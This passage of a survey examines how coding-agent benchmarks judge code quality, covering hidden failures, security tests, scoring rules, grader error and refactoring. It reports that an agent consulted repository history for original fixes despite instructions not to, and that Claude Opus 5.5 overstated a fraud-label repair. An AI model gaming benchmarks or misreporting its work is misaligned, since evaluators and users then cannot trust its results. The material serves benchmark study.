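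The scanner found no such difference for silent fallbacks, where a program substitutes a default value or a weaker method without reporting that something failed. The closest check had 33 failures in the agents' files and 35 in the human ones. The human files did worse on background tasks that nobody monitors. So the study supports the complaint about overbroad `try` blocks but not a general claim that agents hide failures more often than people.

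Parris attributes the result to training on human feedback, which probably penalizes a crash more than a wrong answer that raises no error. The comparison doesn't test this explanation. Parris also designed the scanner around it and doesn't report how many of the scanner's findings a reviewer would call real faults.

In a smaller experiment, Parris asked a language model to grade three files using the scanner's questions. The scanner had failed the files on 22 checks in total, and the model passed them on 17 of those, including many about hidden failures. The two disagreed too often for both to be good measures of robustness, but nobody established which verdicts were correct, so the model may have been too lenient or the scanner too strict.

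Projects often merge agents' error-handling code that no test has run. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the full test suites for 1,664 Python and 213 Java merged pull requests and recorded which of the agents' new lines the tests executed. In Python, the tests missed 81.0% of the lines in error-handling blocks. The figure for Java was 86.0%, but it is based on only 43 lines. Python code was poorly tested in general, with tests also missing 63.1% of simple assignments, and the study has no comparison with human-written code. Still, maintainers who merged these error handlers could usually judge them only by reading the code.

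Agents are also weak at logging, which the better version of `send` relies on. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by agents in 81 repositories. Agents changed logging less often than humans in 58.4% of the repositories, and they failed to comply with explicit requests for logging 67% of the time. Asking for logging in the instructions is therefore a poor substitute for a check that reads the log after a failure.

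### Bad inputs and failing services

Some benchmarks run generated programs to check for errors. In *EvoWeb* (2026), an agent builds a web application and then extends it over a series of requests. After each request, the benchmark checks whether the application still builds and whether it produces errors when opened in a browser. With the model Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the build was broken after 2.5% of requests, but the running application had errors after 36.6%, so checking only the build would have missed most of these errors. They also became more common as the applications grew.

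Pan and colleagues had 16 models write applications, each in one attempt and without a harness. They then ran about four robustness tests per project, using invalid, extreme and unexpected inputs. The 11 models without extended reasoning passed 34% of the functional tests on average, but 71% of the robustness tests. GPT-4o had the highest robustness score, 84%, and one of the lower functional scores, 27%.

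Programs that mostly don't work probably score well on robustness because some of the tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason. If a test requires a function to reject an invalid date, a function that rejects every date passes. A fairer score would count robustness only where the feature works. The study's security score, which counts warnings from a static scanner, has a similar weakness. GPT-3.5 Turbo ties for first place on it, presumably because code that does little triggers few warnings.

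Another method is fault injection, in which an evaluator deliberately makes part of a system fail. Netflix made it popular by causing failures in its own running services. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents this way, with faults such as timeouts and rate limits. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) places a program between an agent and its tools. The program can delay, drop or corrupt the tools' replies, or invent errors. The paper bases its mix of faults on incidents in 1,774 repositories.

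Both benchmarks test how an agent copes when its own tools fail. They don't show whether the code it writes is robust, because an agent that repeats a failed command may still write a script that never retries. The same kind of program could test the contact script by sitting between it and the newsletter service, much like the practice service above. Benchmarks that inject faults into the services behind agents' code seem to be rare, although they would be the most direct test of a rubric's robustness criteria.

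### Attacks on working code

Security researchers have gone much further in running agents' code under hostile conditions. BaxBench (2025) has models write the server side of web applications, then runs attacks designed by experts against the resulting code. SecureVibeBench (2025) gives agents C and C++ tasks in which human developers once introduced a vulnerability.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from Python projects. Each task starts from a feature that a human developer wrote insecurely and the project later repaired. An AI agent deletes the feature and writes a request for it that doesn't mention security. The agent under evaluation must then rebuild the feature.

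Two sets of tests check each solution, one for function and one for security. Before accepting a task, the team runs both sets on three versions of the code. The version without the feature must fail both sets, the insecure version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass everything. People also review every security test and rewrite those that only the original repair could pass. A solution counts as secure only if it also works, which avoids the problem with the robustness scores above.

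In the original study, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code on 57.0% of the tasks, but its code also passed the security tests on only 11.8% of them, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. In one of these, a Django function for checking passwords gave the right answers but returned faster in certain cases. This timing difference could reveal which usernames exist, and ordinary tests miss it because they check only the answer.

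The benchmark contains only features that human developers first implemented insecurely, so these figures don't show that four-fifths of agents' working code is insecure in general. The developers' first versions would all score 0% on security. The agents did somewhat better, although some of the repairs may have been in their training data.

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, has since run newer agents on an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* includes these results up to the end of May 2026:

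| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |

Two combinations tie for the most working code, but one is more than twice as secure as the other, so a functional score is a poor guide to security. Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* shows that the best secure score had risen to 29.0% by August, for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor. In October, Kadam reported a gap of about four in ten tasks for leading agents, which is closer to Codex's 40 points than to the 61 points for GPT-5.5 in Cursor.

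Small differences in this table deserve little weight, because agents can find the original fix in each repository's history. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used this history on 163 of the 200 tasks, despite being told not to. Endor Labs now detects and excludes such cases. In June, *Recall Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) described other inflated scores, some caused by models recalling a published fix and others by scoring flaws. The secure score for GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 17.3% in April to 21.8% in the later table for what appears to be the same run, a bigger change than many of the gaps between agents.

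Prompting an agent to avoid security weaknesses helps only a little. In the original study, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 raised its share of secure solutions from 11.8% to 15.1% when its instructions named the type of weakness to avoid. When it had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share was 14.5%, but its share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

Agents also tend to rely on their own checks. *DualGauge* (2025) describes agents that write a partial defence and never revise it because it passes their own test script. Training may help more than instructions. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained agents to plan and test for security needs that a request doesn't mention, and they completed more tasks both correctly and securely on four benchmarks.

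Kraishan's study of real pull requests found security patterns in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, which seems to point the other way. The difference was mainly because agents less often left passwords in the code or ran text as commands. But Kraishan searched added lines for eight kinds of suspicious text, and the Django password function contains none of them. That function returns too early, a fault that someone can detect only by running it and measuring the time.

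## How verdicts become a score

Tests and model graders judge one criterion at a time, so a benchmark must combine perhaps twenty verdicts into one score. The rule for combining them can determine which of two patches scores higher, even when nobody disputes any of the verdicts.

### Three rules and two patches

Let v be 1 for a criterion that a patch meets and 0 for one that it misses, and let w be the criterion's weight. Benchmarks mostly use one of these rules:

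- share of criteria met = (sum of v) / (number of criteria)
- weighted share = (sum of w × v) / (sum of w)
- gated score = 0 if the patch misses any gating criterion, otherwise the weighted share

Gerek and colleagues use the weighted share, with weights of 3 for must-have criteria, 2 for important criteria and 1 for nice-to-have criteria. A score of 0.8 means the patch meets an estimated 80% of the task's requirements, weighted by importance. It doesn't mean the patch has an 80% chance of passing the tests or that 80% of the work is done. Another rubric for the same task might include different requirements, so raw scores are comparable only between patches graded with the same rubric.

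FrontierCode uses the gated score. sudo L7 and SWE Atlas pass an attempt if and only if it meets every gating criterion, so the other criteria don't affect the leaderboard. On sudo L7, a "partial" verdict on a gating criterion counts as a miss.

For the contact script, suppose that the rubric has the nine criteria from before plus one about a comment, and that three of them are gating:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
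|---|---|---|---|
| Every contact with an email address arrives (gating) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Each copied record matches the original (gating) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The messages identify every refused contact (gating) | 3 | No | Yes |
| A contact without an email address does not stop the run | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| No call can wait forever | 2 | Yes | No |
| One brief network failure leaves no contact uncopied | 2 | Yes | No |
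| A second run creates no duplicates | 2 | Yes | No |
| The code that reads the old service does not depend on the new one | 1 | Yes | No |
| Messages go through `log_event` | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A comment explains how to run the script | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Share of criteria met** | | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| **Weighted share** | | 17/20 = 85% | 13/20 = 65% |
| **Gated score** | | 0% | 65% |

Patch A is better engineered than Patch B in almost every way, but it never checks the new service's error codes, so it can lose customers without reporting a failure. Patch B is crude but doesn't hide failures. Gating puts Patch B ahead of Patch A, which would otherwise score higher.

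Heavier weights could do the same, but ordinary weights can't really turn a criterion into a strict prohibition. Patch B overtakes patch A on the weighted share only if the criterion about refused contacts has a weight above 7, more than twice the maximum on a scale from 1 to 3.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks by engineers from Toptal's talent network, uses a compromise. A patch scores zero if it breaks a "gate", such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched. Missing a "blocker" only caps the score, for example at 60%. With that cap, patch A would get 60% and still lose narrowly to patch B, but it would win if the cap were 70%.

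Partial credit also gives points to an agent that does no work. An empty script meets at least three of the ten criteria, since it never hangs, never crashes on a bad record and never creates duplicates. Vrdoljak and colleagues prevent this by accepting a task only if the untouched code fails every criterion.

### How small failure rates add up

sudo L7 has 374 gating criteria over 60 tasks, or about 6.2 per task. If an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass

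0.9^6.2 ≈ 52%

of its attempts. At 95% per criterion it would pass about 73%. The formula also works backwards. The best model on the leaderboard passes 52.2% of its attempts and the worst 9.4%, which would correspond to meeting about 90% and 68% of the gating criteria. A more than fivefold gap in pass rates can come from a much smaller gap in how often models get each thing right.

But gating criteria are not independent. An agent that misreads a request will probably miss several of them at once, so the misses fall in fewer attempts and more attempts meet every criterion. This raises the pass rate above 52%, and in the extreme case, where an attempt meets either all of its gating criteria or none, it would be 90%. The pass rate is also higher when the number of gating criteria varies between tasks. A task with two gating criteria and a task with ten have an average pass rate of 58%, compared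 with 53% for two tasks with six each.

Some criteria conflict. In the invented webhook request, an agent that did exactly what the user asked was more likely to lose messages. If no attempt missed more than one criterion, the pass rate would fall to 38%. Such conflicts are probably rarer than plain misunderstanding, so 52% is more likely too low than too high.

### Grader error adds up too

The candidate graders for sudo L7 agreed with an engineer on about 86% of verdicts. If verdicts were independent, a grader would match the engineer on all the gating verdicts for 0.86^6.2 ≈ 39% of attempts. A second engineer, who agreed with the first on 85% of verdicts, would do no better.

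A wrong verdict doesn't always change the result, because an attempt that misses three gating criteria still fails if the grader overlooks one of them. But under strict gating, random grader errors lower scores overall, mostly by failing good attempts. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a flawless attempt would pass 39% of the time, since any error would fail it. An attempt with exactly one real miss would pass only 6% of the time, because the grader would have to overlook that miss and judge every other criterion correctly.

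This arithmetic is clearly too gloomy. It implies that even a perfect agent would score 39%, and three models on the leaderboard score more than that. Independence is false here as well, because one vague task or one misunderstood file can cause several wrong verdicts in the same attempt. Clustering of this kind leaves more attempts with no errors at all and pushes the 39% up. The grader may also be more accurate on gating criteria than on the rest, or its mistakes may tend to be lenient. (The 86% covers criteria of every severity, and it belongs to graders other than the one that sudo L7 uses.)

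Vrdoljak and colleagues mostly avoid using a model as a judge. Programs alone grade 90 of their tasks, and criteria judged by a model carry less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight. This makes the scores more repeatable but limits what the benchmark can measure about readability or design.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

A model's score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate p is

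1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of independent attempts. On sudo L7 each model makes three attempts at each of 60 tasks, but it isn't obvious whether n should be 180. If all the tasks were equally hard for a model and its attempts were independent, each attempt would add new information and 180 would be right. If its three attempts at a task always had the same result, the second and third would add nothing, and n would be 60. At a pass rate of 50%, the margin is 7.3 points in the optimistic case and 12.7 in the conservative one.

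Heiner and colleagues use both values because the public leaderboard gives no results for individual tasks. To compare two models, they add the models' values of p(1 − p) under the root:

| Pair on sudo L7 | Gap in points | Optimistic margin | Conservative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.2 | 10.0 | 17.4 |
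| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 27.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |

The 19 models form 171 pairs, and the gap exceeds the conservative margin in 78 of them. The leaderboard divides naturally into a top group of three models, a second group of three and a bottom group of 13. The gap exceeds the margin in all 39 pairs between the top and bottom groups, in 34 of the 39 between the second and bottom groups, and in five of the nine between the top two groups. No gap within a group exceeds it, so someone choosing between the three best models can ignore their order.

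These margins may still be too wide, because all the models attempt the same tasks. A task that is hard for every model lowers both scores in a comparison but doesn't change the gap between them. With results for each task, a researcher can compute the difference task by task and find the margin for that difference. Vrdoljak and colleagues did this for their benchmark, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0%. Each score has a margin of about four points, so the two ranges overlap. The task-by-task comparison puts Fable's lead between 1.6 and 10.5 points, which excludes a tie.

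They also measured how much scores change when the same agents repeat the same tasks. This margin was 0.4 to 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 for the choice of tasks. A leaderboard that shows only the repeat-run margin makes its scores look much more certain than they are. Neither margin accounts for a grader or rubric author who is consistently too harsh, since more tasks of the same sort would repeat the mistake.

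### Succeeding every time

An agent with a pass rate of 50% could solve half the tasks every time or all the tasks half the time. To tell these apart on SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues also count the tasks that an agent passes in all three trials:

| Model and harness | Pass@1 | Tasks passed in all three trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
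| GPT-5.4, minimal harness | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

Sonnet 4.6 is close to Opus 4.6 on Pass@1 but far less reliable. Codex improves GPT-5.4's Pass@1 by 5.5 points over the minimal harness but hardly changes the last column. The extra successes seem to be mostly on tasks the model solves only some of the time.

The last column also shows that trials of the same task tend to agree, though not always. If all tasks were equally hard for GPT-5.4 in Codex and its trials were independent, it would pass all three on only 0.435³ ≈ 8% of the tasks. If its trials always agreed, it would do so on 43.5%. The actual figure is 29.2%, well away from both. Raghavendra and colleagues compute their margin of 3.3 points as if all 852 trials were independent, so it is too narrow. A sample size of 284 tasks would give 5.8 points, and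 a fair margin lies between the two.

Agents can rank differently depending on whether a score counts the tasks they get right at least once or the tasks they get right every time. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. A team that can generate several patches and check them would prefer Opus, while a team that takes the first patch might prefer GPT-6 Astra. Grading errors also lower the all-five count, because wrongly marking down a single run excludes a task that the agent got right every time.

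### Should one miss cost everything?

The case for strict gating is that it matches how code review works. A maintainer would not merge a patch that loses customers just because its comments are tidy. Lu and colleagues define their blockers as a reviewer's hard stops, so a scoring rule that lets other merits offset a failed blocker no longer measures whether the patch is mergeable.

Heiner and colleagues extend this to honesty, on the grounds that one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt everything else. In one sudo L7 task, the user wants trustworthy fraud labels in training data. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and left the code in better shape, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet fixed one real bug, added checks that expose the remaining problems, and explained what it couldn't fix without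 the actual data. The harsh verdict on Opus is reasonable because a user who believed its report might train a model on bad labels.

But gating hides partial progress. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earn full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail rule would make them look almost equally weak. With partial credit, they score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. All-or-nothing rules can also change the ranking. In the January 2026 version of APEX-SWE, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 32.1% of the individual tests on Observability tasks, compared with 27.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini passed every test on 15% of the tasks and Opus on 14%. That gap is only one percentage point, though Gemini led by 35% to 30% on Integration tasks.

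A gated score can also hide differences between models, because it combines how often a model passes with how good its passing patches are. A model scores 50% if half its attempts pass with full marks, or if 62.5% pass with 80% of the marks. Cognition publishes the pass rate next to the score, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page shows only the score.

The more serious objection is that the result depends on which criteria the rubric's author treats as blockers. The jsonschema criterion about multi-line warnings is a blocker, so a patch that sends the later lines straight to the error output gets zero, even though users see the same text. The maintainer has a good reason for wanting this changed, but many reviewers would ask for the change in a comment and merge the patch an hour later. The rubric gives this patch the same score as one that doesn't compile. In SWE Atlas, by contrast, a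 refactoring patch can pass even if it leaves the documentation out of date.

Changing the blocking criteria can change scores a lot. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more of them than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. If the only change had been 43% more independent criteria, each as easy as the old ones, pass rates of 54.6% and 44.2% would have fallen to about 42% and 31%. The extra criteria could therefore explain all of Opus's fall but only about half of Kimi's. The tasks also became larger and more varied, and the new criteria may be harder, which probably accounts for much of the rest of Kimi's fall.

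A benchmark can measure how much its scoring rule affects the results by scoring the same verdicts under several rules. Vrdoljak and colleagues did this for their caps and gates, which had lowered the score of about one run in ten. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9 points higher, and the ranking would stay the same. Surge AI could run the same comparison for sudo L7 without regrading, because verdicts are stored separately from severities, but the sudo L7 leaderboard shows only the strict pass rate.

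## Weaknesses that tests missed and rubrics found

Comparing test results with rubric grades for the same patches is a good way to learn what tests miss. SWE Atlas makes this comparison for refactoring. FrontierCode and sudo L7 mostly publish combined scores, so their evidence about particular weaknesses comes from individual cases.

### Restructuring that stops halfway

SWE Atlas has 70 refactoring tasks, 90 test-writing tasks and 124 questions about how a codebase behaves. The reference solutions for refactoring change between 35 and 2,073 lines and average more than twice the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro. A refactoring task has about 18 tests and 17 criteria on average.

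Raghavendra and colleagues scored several models with both tests and rubrics in the minimal harness. Judged by the tests alone, every model passed 60 to 80% of the time. The share of attempts that met every gating criterion was roughly 15 to 40 points lower. On Scale AI's leaderboard page, they give slightly different ranges, 65 to 75% for the tests and from below 35% to 55% for the rubric. In both sets of figures, strong and weak models have similar test scores but differ more on the rubric.

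The two checks also reject different attempts. In the minimal harness, the best model passed both on about 39% of its attempts. If it passed the tests about 70% of the time and the rubric about 55%, which is what the ranges suggest for a strong model, 100 of its attempts would divide roughly like this:

| | Meets every gating criterion | Misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 39 | 31 |
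| Fails the tests | 16 | 14 |

About 44% of the patches that pass the tests (31 of 70) would then miss a gating criterion. That is close to METR's estimate that maintainers would reject half of such patches, although the two studies used different models and tasks. Rubrics miss problems too, as the 16 attempts in the bottom row show. The SWE Atlas grader only reads the patch, so it can miss a tidy refactoring that breaks something.

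Most of the faults the rubric finds are mundane. For example, an agent moves some logic into a new shared module but doesn't connect every part of the program that should use it. Or it connects them all but doesn't delete the original, so the codebase has two copies. Unused imports and outdated comments are also common.

One task comes from SimpleLogin, a service that hides a user's email address behind aliases. The agent has to move the code that deletes a custom domain out of a web controller and into its own function. A rubric criterion requires it to remove the four imports the controller no longer needs. Ordinary tests would not detect leftover imports, because an unused import rarely changes what a program does.

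A more serious example comes from the k6 project. Its module resolver, which finds and loads scripts, started the main script in two steps. The `SetMain` method stored information that `RunMain` then relied on. The agent had to replace both with a single method, `RunSourceData`, which should return the saved result if a caller requests the same script again. It also had to delete `SetMain` and the two fields that held its information.

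Claude Opus 4.7 did all of this. It routed the new method through a helper that already handled saved results, deleted the old methods and updated the code that had called them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left `SetMain`, `RunMain` and both fields in place, so the next developer would find two ways to start a script and no indication of which to use.

Sonnet's patch also had a fault that a hidden test caught. It ran the script again on every call instead of returning the saved result, so it failed a test that calls the method twice in all three trials. Fixing this would not have removed the leftover methods, and that test would not have revealed them.

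The difficulty depends on the type of refactoring. The four leading combinations of model and harness pass 57 to 67% of the tasks that only move code to a better place. On tasks that require breaking up one large, tangled piece of code, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 pass about half the time and the older models about a third. A likely reason is that a botched move is easier to notice, since a program with a wrong import path usually won't build. A half-untangled function runs as well as it did before, so the agent gets no signal to continue.

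Scores also fall as the required change gets larger, except for the largest tasks, many of which are mass renames. Even the best model misses some of the files that the reference solution changes. Models that search and read more of the codebase tend to do better, perhaps because they find more of the places that need changing, but stronger models might simply search and read more.

### Tests that hold on broken code

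When agents write tests, they make a similar mistake and stop once the obvious part works. In the paperless-ngx task described earlier, GPT-5.4 tested with a mailbox of already processed messages. Its checks, such as whether the mailbox still held two messages, therefore also passed on the stub that does nothing. The rubric found further gaps, including missing edge cases.

Raghavendra and colleagues examined why the strongest models' tests failed the stub check, and repeatedly found tests that covered plenty of code but had weak assertions about the results. From the rubric failures, they conclude that agents test what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. Sometimes an agent misunderstands the codebase and tests a different situation from the one in the request.

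The two checks can conflict. A test that the function leaves processed mail alone satisfies the rubric, but a stub that does nothing also passes that test. The solution is to check in one test both that the function deletes the right mail and that it leaves the rest alone. For instance, the test could start with three messages, only one of which the rule should delete, and check that exactly the other two remain. The stub fails because it deletes nothing, and an implementation that deletes everything fails too.

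The gap between the stub check and the rubric is about 10 to 15 points, smaller than the gap for refactoring. This makes sense because replacing the code with a stub checks tests more strictly than running old tests checks a refactoring. A benchmark can therefore close part of the gap with better checking programs, without using a model grader.

Stronger models write fewer tests, and the ones they write are more precise. A long list of tests is therefore a poor sign of quality, though it may impress a reviewer who doesn't read them. Models also follow conventions that apply to a whole project, such as the choice of test framework, better than local ones, such as the helper functions in the module they are testing. (The local conventions don't affect whether an attempt passes.)

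Agents can stay on the happy path even when they write no code. For one question about SimpleLogin, the agent has to explain why replies sometimes reach the wrong user and support its answer by running the program. GPT-5.4 in Codex started very well. It set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and showed one of them going to the wrong user. But it failed because it never sent a reply to an address that matched no contact, which a mandatory criterion required.

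Sonnet 4.6 found the cause by reading the code but ran only a single reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran nothing that reproduced the problem. Across the questions, 46% of the leading Claude models' failures came from explaining the code without evidence from running it, their most common reason for failing. The leading GPT models more often ran experiments and then left part of the question unanswered. A language model sorted these failures into categories, so the percentage is approximate.

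### Code that works but fits badly

FrontierCode's jsonschema task, described earlier, shows a weakness of another kind, in code that does everything the user can see correctly. The new function, `LOG_WARNING`, adds the prefix "warning:" automatically, which creates a small trap. If the agent calls the function once for every line of a long warning, every line begins with "warning:". The maintainer's solution passes the whole message in one call:

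```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the later lines directly to `std::cerr`, the standard error output:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The second version works only as long as `LOG_WARNING` also writes to `std::cerr`, and nothing in the code reminds a developer of that.

This may be a matter of taste rather than a weakness. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) objects more generally that asking whether a maintainer would merge a patch gets closer to real code review but introduces subjectivity. Lu and colleagues concede that rubric design is "inherently subjective" because the maintainer decides which criteria block a merge and how much the others count.

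But whether Opus's version is more fragile is a question of fact, which anyone can test by making `LOG_WARNING` write to a file and checking what arrives there. The same approach works for many design criteria that sound subjective. A researcher can make a plausible future change and count the places in the code that need editing or break.

Whether the fragility should block the merge is much more a matter of judgement. It depends on how likely the maintainer thinks the change is and how long it would take to find the stray lines afterwards. METR's study of merge decisions showed that maintainers differ in these judgements.

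The wording of the request doesn't fully settle it either. The instruction to encapsulate all warning logs favours the maintainer, since Opus left parts of the warnings outside the function. But the agent was also told to use the function wherever the program prints "warning:" followed by a message, and the later lines have no such prefix, so Opus's reading is a bit literal but not absurd.

There is other evidence that FrontierCode's standard is higher than the one projects usually apply. For 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. According to Cognition, its reviews often found subtle edge cases that the merged code got wrong, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole. Some of the differences may exist only because maintainers could combine several changes or write a new request when creating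 a task. Still, a fair number of merged human patches would probably fail the benchmark. A zero on FrontierCode means that a patch fell short of what a maintainer wanted after 40 hours of thinking about the task.

Version 2.0 puts more weight on a lack of what Cognition calls thoroughness, a weakness that is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. One example of thoroughness is fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. Suppose the shop's owner complains that the contact script crashes on a contact without an email address. An agent that fixes only the `contact["email"]` line has done what the owner asked, but the script will still crash on a contact without a name, because `contact["name"]` has the same bug.

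A test could easily catch this if its author had looked for the second bug. The same is true of many of the faults that rubrics find.

### Hazards nobody mentioned and features nobody needed

In the cases so far, the agent knew what to build and built it imperfectly. sudo L7 also includes cases where the agent should have built something else, or nothing. Ten of its 60 requests rest on a false premise. Nobody answers questions while the agent works, so it has to put any questions in its final report.

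One request is to fix a typo in a variable for Terraform, a tool that keeps a company's servers and networks in line with a written description. The fix takes one line, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over several servers. This is because Terraform sometimes can't adjust existing equipment to match a changed description and replaces it instead. According to Heiner and colleagues, the rubric checks whether the agent notices this risk and warns the user before anyone deploys the change.

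A test of the patch would pass, since the typo is gone. The danger is to equipment that is already running. Terraform can preview its changes, but this usually requires access to the company's cloud account. The agent has no internet access, so it would probably have to work out the danger from the code.

In another request, the user wants a charitable-giving app to let people split a donation between several organisations, as long as the parts add up to the amount pledged. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and new database structures for this. All 267 of its tests passed, along with four browser tests. But the app could already split donations. It now had two systems for the same job, so a developer who changes the rule about pledged amounts has to remember to update both.

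Those tests are good evidence that the new system works, but they don't show whether anyone needed it. The rubric checks whether the agent points to the existing feature and asks what the user is missing. That would have been the most useful answer here, since the user may only have needed to know which button to press, though some users would be annoyed to wait for an agent and get a question back.

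Opus had come across the existing code while exploring the app, so more searching would not have helped. It either didn't understand what it had found or didn't adjust its plan to account for it.

The Terraform and donation cases seem to require opposite behavior. An agent that is suspicious of every request will catch the load balancer problem, but it will also raise false alarms and delay simple work. Heiner and colleagues suggest two explanations for why agents fail at both. Agents may have a single bad habit of accepting requests without examining them, and fixing it would help everywhere. Or they may trade scrutiny against compliance, so that an agent that gets better at spotting hazards also obstructs harmless tasks more. Comparing models of similar overall strength on individual tasks could show which explanation is right, but the leaderboard doesn't include those results.

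In the fraud-label case described earlier, Opus 5.5 failed because it overstated its repair, while Sonnet 5.5 reported its work accurately. An internal comparison found the same contrast on other tasks, and each model passed some that the other failed. Opus tended to investigate more deeply, while Sonnet was more careful in its claims and more often checked the premise of a request before acting on it.

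sudo L7 makes honesty unusually expensive to neglect, as the number of gating criteria for each dimension shows:

| Dimension | Criteria | Gating criteria | Share that are gating | Tasks with a gating criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporting | 90 | 66 | 73% | 48 |
| Functional correctness | 391 | 171 | 44% | 48 |
| Thought partnership | 182 | 51 | 28% | 32 |
| Verification | 255 | 58 | 23% | 37 |
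| Communication | 160 | 35 | 22% | 24 |
| Persistence | 104 | 22 | 21% | 16 |
| Engineering craft | 271 | 53 | 20% | 29 |
| Practical judgment | 106 | 14 | 13% | 7 |

An attempt can fail because of a misleading report in 48 of the 60 tasks, the same number as for code that doesn't work. It can fail because of poor design in only 29, and because of needless complexity, which comes under practical judgment, in seven. An agent that writes clumsy code and describes it honestly could therefore do fairly well, so the pass rate better reflects whether a user can trust an agent than whether its code is easy to maintain.

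### Where the models stand

These are the latest scores for the benchmarks that put the most weight on quality:

| Benchmark | Date | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| sudo L7 | 13 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 52.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 46.1%, GPT-6.1 Sol 33.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6%, Gemini 4 Argon 26.3% |
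| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful solves | 30 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied, then Claude Opus 4.8 30.5% |
| SWE Atlas refactoring | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 54.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 46.7%, GPT-5.5 44.8% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because FrontierCode reports a weighted score, the others report the share of tasks or attempts that pass, and each benchmark uses its own criteria for what should block a patch. The SWE Atlas scores have margins of error of almost seven points either way, so the order of those four models means little.

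Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on sudo L7, came out on November 9 with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), too late for Cognition's October table, so the best FrontierCode score may already be higher than 45.5%. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* now includes a separate run of FrontierCode 2.0, with three attempts at each of 132 tasks, so outsiders can partly check Cognition's results. In that run, an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the solution.

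The three models that tied on Senior SWE-Bench often solved different tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that each solved 33 tasks tastefully, but only 13 were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. Their weaknesses overlap only partly, so a team could solve many more tasks by having several models attempt each one, if it could reliably choose the best patch.

### How fast the scores are rising

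In June 2026, the headline result from FrontierCode was that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 13.4%. That number is for Diamond, the 50 hardest of the 150 tasks. Opus scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Since each set contains the smaller ones, simple subtraction gives an estimate for each third of the benchmark. If x is the score on the middle 50 tasks, then

(13.4 + x) / 2 = 34.3, so x ≈ 55%

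and the same method gives the score on the easiest 50:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6, the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

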